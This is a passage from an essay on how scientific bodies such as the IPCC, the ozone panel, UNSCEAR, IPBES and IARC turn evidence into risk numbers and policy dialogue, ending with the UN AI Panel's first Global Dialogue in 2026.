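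By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The most famous projection that looks better by this measure is the one climate scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. The warming in his middle scenario, which he called perhaps the most plausible, was about 54% higher than what followed. Much of the error came from the forcing, which rose 27% faster in his scenario than in reality. This was mainly because he expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. The warming per unit of forcing was still roughly a fifth too high (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21), though within the uncertainty.

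The result mostly supports the common interpretation that climate physics is reliable and social assumptions are not, but there are some complications. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change in temperature. The average score was 0.69 both with and without the correction for forcing, even though the correction made five more projections match observations and caused one to stop matching. Estimates of past forcing are also uncertain, which widens the error bars and makes a match easier.

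Some of the early successes were also partly luck. Several modellers in the 1970s left out the time the oceans take to warm up, which made their projected warming too high. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, for example, scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 once the forcing was taken into account. Leaving out the other gases had nothing to do with predicting human behaviour, so not every error in the forcing is evidence against the social assumptions.

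Still, scientists projected global warming fairly well at a time when many people thought the world had been cooling, and the researchers found no general tendency to exaggerate. The IPCC's sixth assessment reproduces the comparison in a figure titled *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*. One of the researchers, Gavin Schmidt, directs the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, but the team published its code and data, so anyone can check the work.

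The test covers only average global temperature, which is about the easiest thing to project. It does not cover regional rainfall, flood damage or the integrated assessment models. The scenarios' social projections have needed large corrections. For example, demographers added a billion people to the middle population projection for 2100 between the original SSPs of about 2013 and their 2024 update.

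### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

When the IPCC published its 40 scenarios in 2000, it did not say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that officials need probabilities to judge how serious a danger is, and that if the experts who know the scenarios best refuse to estimate those probabilities, everyone else will have to guess.

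Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, which are impossible for the twenty-first century. They argued that future emissions depend on choices people have not made yet, so any probability would be an opinion that could be mistaken for a measurement.

Schneider was right that people would guess. Researchers often used one high-emissions scenario from the 1992 set as their baseline, although a review requested by the IPCC had recommended using all six. Yet most scenario builders still agree with Grübler and Nakicenovic. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no probabilities for the new scenarios because, they write, the existing methods require subjective judgements that many of their colleagues do not share. They also warn against treating the medium scenario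 as the most likely.

Their position is not quite consistent, however, because they do make judgements of probability, though without numbers. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", admit that plausibility is subjective, and drop SSP5-8.5 because it no longer qualifies. They also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between.

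The missing scenario probabilities matter to anyone who has to plan. Hausfather puts the chance of more than 4°C of warming by 2150 at about 25% in the medium scenario and 60% in the high one. An engineer designing a sea wall needs a single figure, so she has to weight the scenarios herself, though she is less qualified to do so than the people who declined to. If she considers only these two scenarios and thinks they are equally likely, she gets about 43%. If she gives the medium scenario a 90% chance instead, she gets 28.5%.

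Governments read these reports to decide what to do about emissions, so a probability for the high scenario is partly a prediction of how they will react to it. If the figure frightened them into cutting emissions, it would turn out to be wrong. This argument against probabilities is better than the one about repeated observations, which would rule out most forecasts, but it applies only to the parts of a scenario that governments control. Experts could have estimated how likely coal was to stay cheaper than solar power under given policies, and that would have helped with the most bitter dispute about climate scenarios.

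### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

RCP8.5, published in 2011, is a scenario of very high emissions in which coal use grows about fivefold by 2100. Its developers chose it to have higher emissions than about 90% of the scenarios then available that assumed no climate policy. Many researchers nevertheless called it "business as usual" and presented its results as what would happen without action.

The mistake was understandable, because global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and actual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, also blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. The label made things worse by suggesting a single path, when many futures are possible without new climate policy.

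In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi called the expansion of coal use in the worst-case scenario "exceptionally unlikely", and in 2020 Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting that scenario as the most likely one. By then emissions had flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a middle pathway.

Others defended continued use of RCP8.5. Some pointed out that total emissions so far were still consistent with it. Others argued that researchers need a high scenario to find dangers that appear only at high temperatures. They also argued that warming may itself release carbon dioxide and methane, so moderate human emissions could cause more forcing than expected. These are good reasons to study very high warming, but they don't justify telling a city council to expect RCP8.5.

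The scientists also disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever realistic. Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that people have since made it implausible. Hausfather, Peters and Forster think the world was probably never heading there. They compare the new medium scenario with the average of the old no-policy scenarios, which gave about 3.5°C, and conclude that technology and policy have cut expected warming by around 0.7°C, though they admit that nobody can know the true baseline. The medium scenario is about 1.7°C below RCP8.5, so by their estimate more than half of the apparent progress comes from dropping a starting point that was too high.

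American politicians also took up the dispute. In May 2025, a White House order rightly called it misleading to present RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, and Van Vuuren, who has helped develop such scenarios for years, agrees. A year later, US President Donald Trump went much further and wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied that it does not own the scenarios, which is true and follows from the 2006 decision. Several newspapers still repeated the claim that RCP8.5 was the IPCC's own, so a panel that uses other people's scenarios in its reports can expect to be blamed for them.

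### Discount rates and carbon removal

The third complaint is that integrated assessment models hide political choices inside technical settings. One such setting is the discount rate, which determines how much less a future cost counts than the same cost today. Suppose it costs $50 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide now and $300 to take a tonne out of the air in 2100. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the $300 counts as only about $8 today, so the cheapest plan is to emit now and clean up later. At 2%, it counts as about $69, so the cheapest plan is to cut emissions now. The discount rate has the same kind of effect in real models, and a minister who sees only the resulting curve would not know that it depended on the weight the modellers gave to people living in 2100.

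Critics suspect that this is one reason why so many scenarios that meet the climate goals rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and that optimism about technology is another. A common method in the models is to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide, which nobody does at anything near the required scale. *Scenarios* describes the worry that such methods come to seem unavoidable because they appear in nearly every scenario, while modellers rarely explore alternatives such as large lifestyle changes or economies that stop growing. Governments may then feel free to cut emissions slowly. The climate scientist Kevin Anderson has called the models "the wrong tool for the job".

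In the new low-to-negative scenario, people remove 2,360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2150, equal to about 60 years of emissions at today's rate. Roughly 1,750 billion tonnes of that would go underground, which exceeds the prudent limit of 1,460 billion tonnes proposed in one recent study. Even in the very-low scenario, whose designers tried to keep removal small, the total is 655 billion tonnes.

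Modellers reply that many of these weaknesses are not inherent to the models and that they are working to fix them. They have put their scenarios in a public database, documented the models on a wiki and released more of their code. This helps other modellers more than it helps governments, most of which have nobody who could check a discount rate in the code.

Van Vuuren and colleagues defend their scenarios differently, arguing that they serve a narrow purpose. Climate models need only emissions and land use as inputs, and many different societies could produce the same emissions. They leave questions of fairness, such as whether poor countries stay poor in a scenario, to later research, and encourage other teams to reach the same emissions by other routes. This is a good defence for physicists studying how the climate responds, but it does little about the risk that a finance minister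 will read the low scenario as a plan and conclude that later governments will be able to store the carbon underground.

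## When have other scientific bodies put numbers on risk, and when have they declined?

Climate projections need assumptions about how billions of people will farm, travel and heat their homes until 2100. Ozone projections need far fewer assumptions, and experts have given governments dates for the ozone layer's recovery. Radiation experts publish risk estimates for large doses but advise against the common practice of multiplying tiny doses by large populations to estimate how many people will be harmed. Biodiversity experts rely mostly on scenarios, and the World Health Organization's cancer agency judges whether something can cause cancer without estimating how often it does.

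### Ozone: a short list of chemicals

The ozone layer shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. Chlorine and bromine, which destroy it, came mostly from a few families of industrial chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers. In a 1987 treaty, the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit these chemicals and to review the limits at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One of these, the Scientific Assessment Panel, covers the atmosphere.

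The US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, helped to produce that panel's tenth report, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). The panel expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 across most of the rest of the world.

The panel can give such dates partly because chemists can rank the chemicals on one scale. A chemical's ozone depletion potential is the amount of ozone that one kilogram of it destroys, divided by the amount destroyed by one kilogram of CFC-11, a common refrigerant at the time. CFC-11 scores 1. In the treaty, halon-1301, a gas for putting out fires, scores 10, and the related halon-1211 scores 3. Governments multiply tonnes by these scores and limit the total for each group of chemicals. A country with an allowance of 30 could use 3 tonnes of halon-1301 or 10 tonnes of halon-1211 and do about the same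 damage.

The 1987 treaty also covered only eight chemicals, made by a fairly small number of companies, and even today it covers only about a hundred.

To project the ozone layer's recovery, scientists estimate how much of each ozone-depleting chemical people will still release and calculate how fast those chemicals will leave the air. If emissions stop, the share of a gas left after *t* years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is its average lifetime. CFC-12 has a lifetime of just over 100 years, so about 61% of it would remain after 50 years. This slow decay prolongs the damage but makes it easier to project, because much of the chlorine that will destroy ozone in 2050 is already in the air. The scientists then use a chemical model to calculate how much ozone the remaining chlorine and bromine will destroy.

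The panel's scientists can repeat the calculation with different phase-out rules. In the 2022 report, they estimate that chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would return to 1980 levels two years sooner if people stopped using methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods. Ending leaks from chemical plants that use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials would bring that return forward by almost four years. Governments can weigh these gains against the cost of each measure, and the panel doesn't tell them which to choose.

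At a meeting in Rome in 2019, governments told the panel to assess the ozone layer's "future evolution" and possible policy scenarios, but they did not negotiate the findings. NOAA describes a meeting in Geneva where 74 people, mainly the report's authors and reviewers, approved the summary line by line, which government delegates do in the IPCC.

Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol repeatedly as the reports came out. In 1987, they agreed only to halve the use of the main CFCs. In 1990, they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. We can't tell from the dates alone how much the projections contributed, since companies were developing substitutes at the same time.

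### Where the ozone projections went wrong

Between 2016 and 2020, chlorine from the controlled chemicals fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year, close to the panel's 2018 projection. Industrial emissions differed more from what was expected. Governments had exempted chemicals that factories turn into other products, assuming that only about 0.5% of the amount produced would escape and that production would fall. Production has instead risen, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that typically 3.6% escapes. They project that ozone recovery over the middle latitudes could come 7 years later (range 6 to 11) than under the old assumption.

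As with the old climate projections, the assumptions about human behavior were less accurate than the science. But ozone scientists, unlike climate scientists, can often catch such errors by sampling the air. They noticed that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than expected after governments had banned its production, and traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China. Emissions then fell substantially.

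They have found a similar gap for HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant production that harms the climate more than the ozone layer. Its emissions are up to eight times larger than expected. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 asked the panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. But the governments could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations, and without those it will remain hard to tell where the gas comes from.

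The modelling of the chemistry is also imperfect. Climate and chemistry models produce a small ozone recovery in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, but instruments have not detected it.

Weather also makes it hard to judge a long projection by a single year. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. The 2025 hole was the fifth-smallest since 1992 (ABC Audio, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). A better test is the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals above the Antarctic, which has fallen by about a third since 2000 relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

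The final author meeting for the next ozone assessment took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary is already out and the full report will follow at the end of the year.

### Radiation: 249 deaths that nobody could find

The UN General Assembly set up its Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) in 1955, when countries were testing nuclear weapons in the open air. The committee reviews how much radiation people receive from each source and how much a given dose raises their risk of cancer.

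Part of how radiation causes cancer is well known. UNSCEAR's *Report to the General Assembly* explains that radiation kills some cells and alters others, and that an altered cell which repairs itself badly may eventually lead to cancer. But estimates of the size of the risk come mainly from counting cases. NCRP, an American council on radiation protection, writes that the estimates UNSCEAR and similar bodies use rely "very heavily" on studies of people. The most important of these studies follow the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for whom researchers could reconstruct individual doses and count cancers over decades.

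This evidence is much weaker for small doses. According to the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, UNSCEAR counts doses below 100 millisieverts as low, and cancer risk rises in proportion to dose above about that level. The survivors also received their doses all at once, while people near a leaking reactor may receive theirs over years. Beyea (2012) points out that until 2005 almost no large study had directly shown a risk from such drawn-out exposure.

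Regulators usually fill the gap with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, so half the dose carries half the risk and only a zero dose carries none. With this model, anyone can calculate deaths from an accident, however small the doses.

Suppose an accident gives 51.3 million people an extra 0.097 millisieverts each, about as much as they get from nature in two weeks. Suppose also that each sievert, or 1,000 millisieverts, adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, which is close to the figure that radiation protection experts use. Then:

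51,300,000 people × 0.000097 sieverts × 0.05 deaths per sievert ≈ 249 deaths

The result is an estimate, not a count of deaths. The population and dose are precise, since they come from a census and instruments, but the risk per sievert comes from people who received doses perhaps a thousand times higher. If that risk is half as large at tiny doses, the estimate is 124 deaths. If there is a safe threshold, it is zero, and if small doses do more harm per sievert than large ones, it could be 500. Multiplying by 51.3 million people does not show which of these is right.

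Counting deaths afterwards couldn't settle it either. If a fifth of this population, about 10.3 million people, would die of cancer anyway, chance would typically move the total by nearly 3,000 in either direction. An extra 249 deaths would be too few to detect against that variation. But if 10,000 people each received a full sievert, the same coefficient would give 500 deaths beyond the expected 2,000. Chance would typically move that total by only about 40, so researchers would certainly notice the increase.

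UNSCEAR therefore advised in 2012 against multiplying such doses by large numbers of people to estimate how many will fall ill. World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice* quotes the advice as covering extra doses "equivalent to or below natural background levels". Some copies say "low doses" and others "very low doses", but both versions have the same background-level limit.

In the same report, the committee still accepted that health authorities may need projected cases to compare options, provided that they apply the method consistently, take full account of the uncertainty and treat the cases as notional. A government choosing between two sites for a nuclear plant could reasonably compare the figure of 249 for one with 600 for the other, but not tell the public that 249 people will die.

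UNSCEAR advised that the risk from doses around the natural background, which averages about 2.4 millisieverts a year worldwide, is too uncertain to multiply by the number of people exposed. That risk may still be greater than zero. The advice does not support a commentator in the Breakthrough Institute's *‘No Clinically Observable Effects’ From Fukushima Radiation*, who took the UNSCEAR report to show that doses below 100 millisieverts are "no big deal" and that the linear model doesn't apply to them.

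UNSCEAR leaves safety limits to others. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, recommends them, and governments decide whether to adopt them. Britain's former Health Protection Agency used UNSCEAR's reviews when it advised ministers on those recommendations. Regulators still mostly rely on the linear model. That seems sensible to me, because they can set a cautious exposure limit without knowing how many people would die without it.

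### Biodiversity: scenarios for different decisions

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has a much harder subject. Scientists haven't described most species, and farming, fishing, pollution, climate change and invasive species all reduce biodiversity, often together. The same road or dam can be disastrous in one forest and nearly harmless in another.

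In 2016, IPBES published an assessment of the scenarios and models that researchers use for biodiversity. Its experts sorted scenarios by the decision they serve. Take an invented country with forest on 40% of its land:

- In an exploratory scenario, researchers ask what could happen to the forest by 2050 if, for example, food prices stay high or people move to the cities. This helps a government notice a problem early.
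- In a target-seeking scenario, they start with a goal, such as keeping the 40%, and work backwards to combinations of crop yields, diets and nature reserves that would achieve it.
- In a policy-screening scenario, they compare specific measures, such as paying landowners to keep trees or banning clearance.

The experts also described a fourth use, in which researchers compare a past policy's results with what would have happened without it. Any of the four uses can include numbers, but the classification is still useful because an exploratory scenario does little to help a government compare two measures, however good the model behind it.

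The 2016 assessment also found that scenarios built for climate research did not fully suit biodiversity research. They cover the whole world over a century, while many decisions about nature are local and take effect within a few years. A low-carbon scenario may even be bad for wildlife if people plant energy crops on grassland.

IPBES later went further and developed the Nature Futures Framework, whose foundations its member governments welcomed in 2022. The experts begin with what people value about nature. Some people want to protect species for their own sake, some want clean water and pollination, and others care about a landscape because it is part of their culture. The framework puts these three kinds of value at the corners of a triangle, and people can place the future they want anywhere inside it. Modellers then look for ways to reach that future.

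In the forest example, supporters of the first view might close the forest to people, while supporters of the third might want the families who have always hunted there to stay. A better estimate of the number of species would not settle that disagreement. The framework makes it visible before anyone builds a model, which avoids the problem with discount rates in climate models. But the framework produces several desirable futures and no way to choose between them, so governments still have to negotiate.

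IPBES's best-known finding, from 2019, is that around one million species face extinction. The experts assumed there were about 8.1 million animal and plant species, including 5.5 million insects. They applied the threat rate for well-studied groups, about 25%, to the 2.6 million other species, and a tentative 10% to the insects. That gives 1.2 million, so "around one million" is fair. Like the radiation calculation, this multiplies a rate from a well-studied group by a huge population that nobody has examined. IPBES rounded the result more cautiously, but most of the headlines left out the word "tentative". When governments set new biodiversity targets in 2022, they included a goal of protecting 30% of land and sea by 2030, which they can measure without knowing how many species exist.

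### Cancer: hazard without risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is at a given level of exposure. A shark is a hazard to a person on the beach, but it poses almost no risk until the person enters the water.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies hazards by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how much they increase the risk. Its expert groups put agents in Group 1 if they cause cancer in humans, Group 2A if they probably do, Group 2B if they possibly do, and Group 3 if the evidence is too weak to tell. Suppose one chemical raises the number of heavy users who get a certain cancer from 20 in 1,000 to 21, and another raises it from 20 to 300. If the evidence for both is conclusive, both belong in Group 1.

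In 2015, IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco, and newspapers compared bacon with cigarettes. At the time, the agency cited outside estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from tobacco.

Earlier in the same year, an IARC group had put glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic". It found limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals and strong evidence that the chemical can damage DNA. "Probably" describes how confident the experts were that glyphosate can cause cancer at all, but many people read it as meaning that glyphosate would probably give them cancer. The group did not estimate how many farmers would fall ill after twenty years of spraying, or assess whether traces in breakfast cereal are harmful.

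Later in 2015, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) disagreed with IARC about the hazard, concluding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. They disagreed partly because IARC considered only publicly available studies and included research on commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while EFSA also used unpublished company studies and judged glyphosate alone. Defenders of glyphosate often mistakenly explained the conflict by saying that IARC had assessed the hazard and EFSA the risk. That explanation works better for a joint WHO and UN food panel, which concluded in 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through people's diet.

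Governments reacted differently to IARC's classification of glyphosate. The European Union renewed its approval of the chemical in 2017 and again in 2023. California added it to its list of cancer-causing chemicals because of the classification, and then had to decide what daily exposure required a warning. State scientists extrapolated from tumours in mice and set the threshold at 1,100 micrograms a day, the dose at which they expected no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the state could not force companies to print the warning, since most regulators disagreed with IARC. Meanwhile, juries awarded large sums to people with cancer who had used glyphosate.

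IARC had good reasons for classifying the hazard without estimating the risk. Exposure differs enormously between a farm worker in Brazil and a shopper in Norway, so a single global risk figure would not describe either of them. But California could not apply the classification until someone produced a number, and the state's scientists had no more evidence than IARC did. A separate body can reasonably estimate the risk, but it helps if readers know from the start that the first body has not done so.

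### What made the numbers possible

Four conditions explain most of these decisions: whether the experts knew how the cause produced the harm, could measure exposure, had a limited list of causes, and could observe the outcome.

| Case | Known mechanism | Measurable exposure | Bounded list of causes | Observable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | Yes, from air samples | Mostly | Yes, every year |
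| Radiation, high doses | Mostly | Yes | Yes, if researchers can compare similar people | Yes |
| Radiation, very low doses | Disputed | Yes | No, other causes of cancer swamp it | No |
| Biodiversity | In part | In part | No | Only for well-studied species |
| Glyphosate | Disputed | For some groups, such as farm workers | No, lymphoma has many causes | Yes, but the cause of a single case is unclear |

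Ozone comes closest to meeting all four, though the list of causes turned out to be longer than governments had assumed. I think observation matters most because it lets experts find out when they are wrong about the other three. Ozone scientists discovered the excess CFC-11 by measuring the air. By contrast, if the calculated figure of 249 radiation deaths were wrong by a factor of ten, nobody would find out.

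The conditions apply to each question separately, so one body can publish numbers for some harms and decline to for others. UNSCEAR, for example, does so for high radiation doses but not for very low ones. An AI panel could do the same, if any of the harms it studies meet the conditions. The conditions also don't fully determine what a body publishes. IARC could attach risk estimates to tobacco, where the evidence is excellent, but its classification would still put tobacco and bacon in the same group, because the agency designed it to rate the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, not the size of the risk.

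## How does a scientific body support policy dialogue, and does it affect decisions?

Governments can ignore even a well-founded estimate, but they will find that harder if they chose the question and had a chance to challenge the answer. This is the main reason to build a dialogue around an assessment.

Such a dialogue usually has four parts. Governments say what they want to know. Experts then brief them and answer questions. Somebody writes a summary, which governments either negotiate or receive. Finally, governments commission more work on whatever is still unclear. Many bodies leave out a part. For example, governments set the ozone panel's questions, but scientists approve its summary.

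It is hard to tell whether any of this changes decisions. Officials praise most reports, so praise is weak evidence. A treaty that contains the experts' figures is much better evidence, though the signatories may only have promised what they already planned to do. Bommasani credits the IPCC with broad changes in international practice and notes that its six assessments were closely tied to agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But governments want IPCC reports to be ready for major negotiations, so the dates would match even if the reports had no influence on the negotiators.

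### Relevant, credible and legitimate

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* that scientific work is more likely to influence decisions when its users see it as relevant, credible and legitimate. Work is relevant (they write "salient") if it helps with a decision the user faces. It is credible if its evidence and arguments are technically sound. It is legitimate if the process that produced it was fair and took account of people with different values and interests.

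Credibility and legitimacy are judgements by particular users. A physicist may find a report credible while a delegate whose country had no author on it finds it illegitimate, and both judgements may be reasonable.

Improving one of the three aims also usually harms another. If a panel recruits authors from every region, more governments will consider it fair, but its report will take longer and may come after the decision. If a ministry picks the question, it will find the answer useful, but its opponents will distrust that answer. The UN Panel's first report was timely, but haste probably caused some of its mistakes.

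Cash and colleagues recommend that experts and users talk throughout the work, explain their terms to each other and agree on rules for settling disputes. Their evidence comes from case studies, so a panel can't use it to work out how much credibility to give up for a given gain in legitimacy.

### Approving a summary line by line

IPCC scientists draft a summary for policymakers, and delegates from more than 100 governments then spend about a week approving each sentence by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the full report. This process lets delegates cut or soften a finding but makes it hard for them to insert a false one.

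In return, governments are committed to the text. A minister who dislikes a sentence in the summary has to explain why her delegation accepted it, and negotiators can quote it without first arguing about whether it is true. Bommasani attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments' role in choosing its experts and setting its scope.

The drawback became obvious in Berlin in April 2014, when delegates met to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The draft summary included figures showing emissions for each of the World Bank's four country income groups. Much of the growth since 2000 had come from upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Existing climate agreements put the main obligations on a list of mostly rich countries drawn up in 1992, and governments were about to negotiate a new agreement. Several developing countries objected because they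 feared the figures would be used to argue for giving them new obligations. The delegates could not agree on an alternative, so the figures appeared only in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that the process had sacrificed scientific integrity for political credibility. Other authors were more sympathetic to the objectors, because any grouping of countries suggests who should act. Suppose one country has a billion people and emits 5 billion tonnes a year, and another has 50 million people and emits 500 million tonnes. The first emits ten times as much in total, but the second emits twice as much per person. Both comparisons are accurate, but delegates can guess which one will hurt their country in a negotiation.

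This makes the deletion easier to understand, but readers of the summary still lost information that the authors considered important. Two or three groupings side by side would have served them better. The UN Panel doesn't negotiate its text, so its figure for the American share of computing power reached readers unchanged, but no government has to stand by it.

### The Structured Expert Dialogue

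In 2010, governments in the UN climate talks set a goal of keeping warming below 2°C. Small island states wanted 1.5°C, so as a compromise, governments agreed to review by 2015 whether the goal was strict enough. For this review, they set up the Structured Expert Dialogue, a series of sessions from June 2013 to February 2015 where delegates heard presentations from IPCC authors and other experts and questioned them.

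Two co-facilitators, one from a rich country and one from a developing country, ran these sessions and wrote the final report themselves, so the delegates did not negotiate a text. This left delegates free to ask basic questions, such as how much worse 2°C would be than 1.5°C for coral reefs, and to hear that researchers had done little work on the difference.

In the May 2015 report, the co-facilitators rejected the idea that warming of up to 2°C was safe. They called 2°C a "defence line" and wrote that less warming would be preferable, although the science on 1.5°C was less robust. That is close to a recommendation, because how much damage to accept is a political question.

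Seven months later, in the Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. This goal closely resembles the dialogue's report, which governments formally took note of at the same conference. The sessions probably helped supporters of 1.5°C by giving them an official document to cite, but it is much harder to show that the experts changed any government's mind. Island states had campaigned for 1.5°C for years before the first session and had gathered many allies by 2015. Saudi Arabia, which opposed a stricter goal, had resisted drawing conclusions from the dialogue that June.

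The effect on research is easier to trace. Because little was known about 1.5°C of warming, governments meeting in Paris invited the IPCC to write a special report on it. Researchers produced new studies for the report, which the IPCC published in 2018.

### RAINS: negotiating with a model

Negotiators under Europe's air pollution convention of 1979 used a computer model during their talks. Sulphur dioxide from power stations drifts across borders and falls as acid rain, which damages lakes and forests. In the first sulphur protocol, in 1985, each signatory agreed to cut its emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. This simple rule ignored where the sulphur fell and how much each cut would cost. Britain, one of the largest emitters, did not sign.

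For the next protocol, negotiators turned to RAINS, the Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model. Researchers had built it at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which scientific organisations from both sides of the Cold War had founded in 1972. The modellers combined four sets of information:

- how much sulphur each country would emit, given its expected use of coal, oil and other fuels
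- what it would cost each country to emit less, starting with the cheapest measures
- what share of each country's emissions would land in each square of a map of Europe
- how much sulphur the soils and lakes in each square could absorb without long-term harm, which is called the critical load.

The program then searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that met a given target in every square. In mathematical form, it minimised

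total cost = C₁(E₁) + C₂(E₂) + … + Cₙ(Eₙ)

subject, for every square *j*, to

a₁ⱼE₁ + a₂ⱼE₂ + … + aₙⱼEₙ + bⱼ ≤ Tⱼ

E₁ is the first country's emissions, and C₁(E₁) is what it costs that country to cut them to that level. The number a₁ⱼ is the share of its emissions that lands in square *j*, bⱼ is sulphur from sources the negotiators don't control, such as volcanoes, and Tⱼ is the target for the square.

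An invented case with two countries and one forest shows why the results could be surprising. Country A can avoid a tonne of sulphur emissions for €200, but only 10% of its sulphur reaches the forest. Country B pays €500 a tonne, and 50% of its sulphur gets there. To keep 10,000 tonnes a year off the forest, either A alone would have to cut 100,000 tonnes, for €20 million, or B alone would have to cut 20,000 tonnes, for €10 million. If both cut the same amount, each would have to cut about 16,700 tonnes, for a total of about €11.7 million. The cheapest plan is for B to make all the cuts, even though a tonne costs more there. B may well object, particularly if the forest is in A.

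The negotiators chose the targets. They first wanted to bring sulphur deposition below the critical load everywhere, but RAINS runs showed that this was impossible in parts of Europe even with the best available equipment. They then asked for runs with weaker targets. The target that became the basis for the talks was to close at least 60% of the gap between deposition and the critical load. For example, if 15 units of sulphur fell on a square that could absorb 5, the gap was 10 units, and closing 60% of it meant reducing deposition to 9 units.

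Delegates who distrusted a result could also check the data behind it, because governments supplied figures on their own energy use and made their own maps of critical loads. Research groups at Imperial College London and the Stockholm Environment Institute ran similar models, which made it harder to dismiss an awkward result as a quirk of RAINS. In the terms of Cash and colleagues, RAINS was relevant because negotiators chose the targets, credible because other groups could compare results, and legitimate largely because every country had contributed its own data to a model that no single government controlled.

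In Oslo in June 1994, countries signed a second sulphur protocol that set each of them a different limit, based on the 60% runs. An annex lists critical sulphur depositions for the squares of the map. This is about as strong as evidence of influence gets, because the treaty includes the experts' concept and readers can compare the national limits with the model's results.

The negotiators did not copy the results exactly, though. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, while Britain promised only 50% by then and 80% by 2010. The protocol's effect on air pollution is also less clear. British power companies were already switching from coal to gas, and heavy industry in eastern Europe had collapsed, so emissions would have fallen a good deal even without the protocol.

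In this case, projections were part of the dialogue. RAINS produced conditional projections without probabilities, and the negotiators responded to each run with a new question. It helped that they were dealing with one pollutant from known chimneys and had agreed on what counted as harm.

### The first Global Dialogue on AI

Governments had their first chance to question the UN Panel's co-chairs on 19 June 2026, at an informal General Assembly meeting in New York. The Panel had not yet published its report, so delegates asked their questions without having read it. Microphones switched off after five minutes for groups of countries and three minutes for single countries.

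According to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". They also asked how to pay for AI in poorer countries and get technology to them. The European Union asked how the Panel would settle scientific disagreements and show them in the report, and how it could, "without overstepping its mandate", tell governments that they needed to act. Recommending measures would make the Panel more relevant to developing countries, but other governments might then see it as less legitimate.

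The EU also suggested nine subjects for the Panel's thematic briefs. The Panel now plans briefs on two of them, the environment and the effects of AI on children. It already had working groups on both subjects, so these plans don't clearly show that governments are setting its agenda.

Ressa warned the delegates that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center". She told them to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This was useful, but the delegates still had to guess how far the group's concern went beyond what the report expressed.

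#### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July, five days after the report came out. The UN's *Setting the Scene*, the programme for the opening session, allots the Panel one hour for presentations by the co-chairs and "brief reflections" from other members, governments and other participants. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists three and a half hours for prepared government statements. Four thematic discussions covered the effects of AI, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights. The last two ran at the same time, so a delegate who came alone could attend only one.

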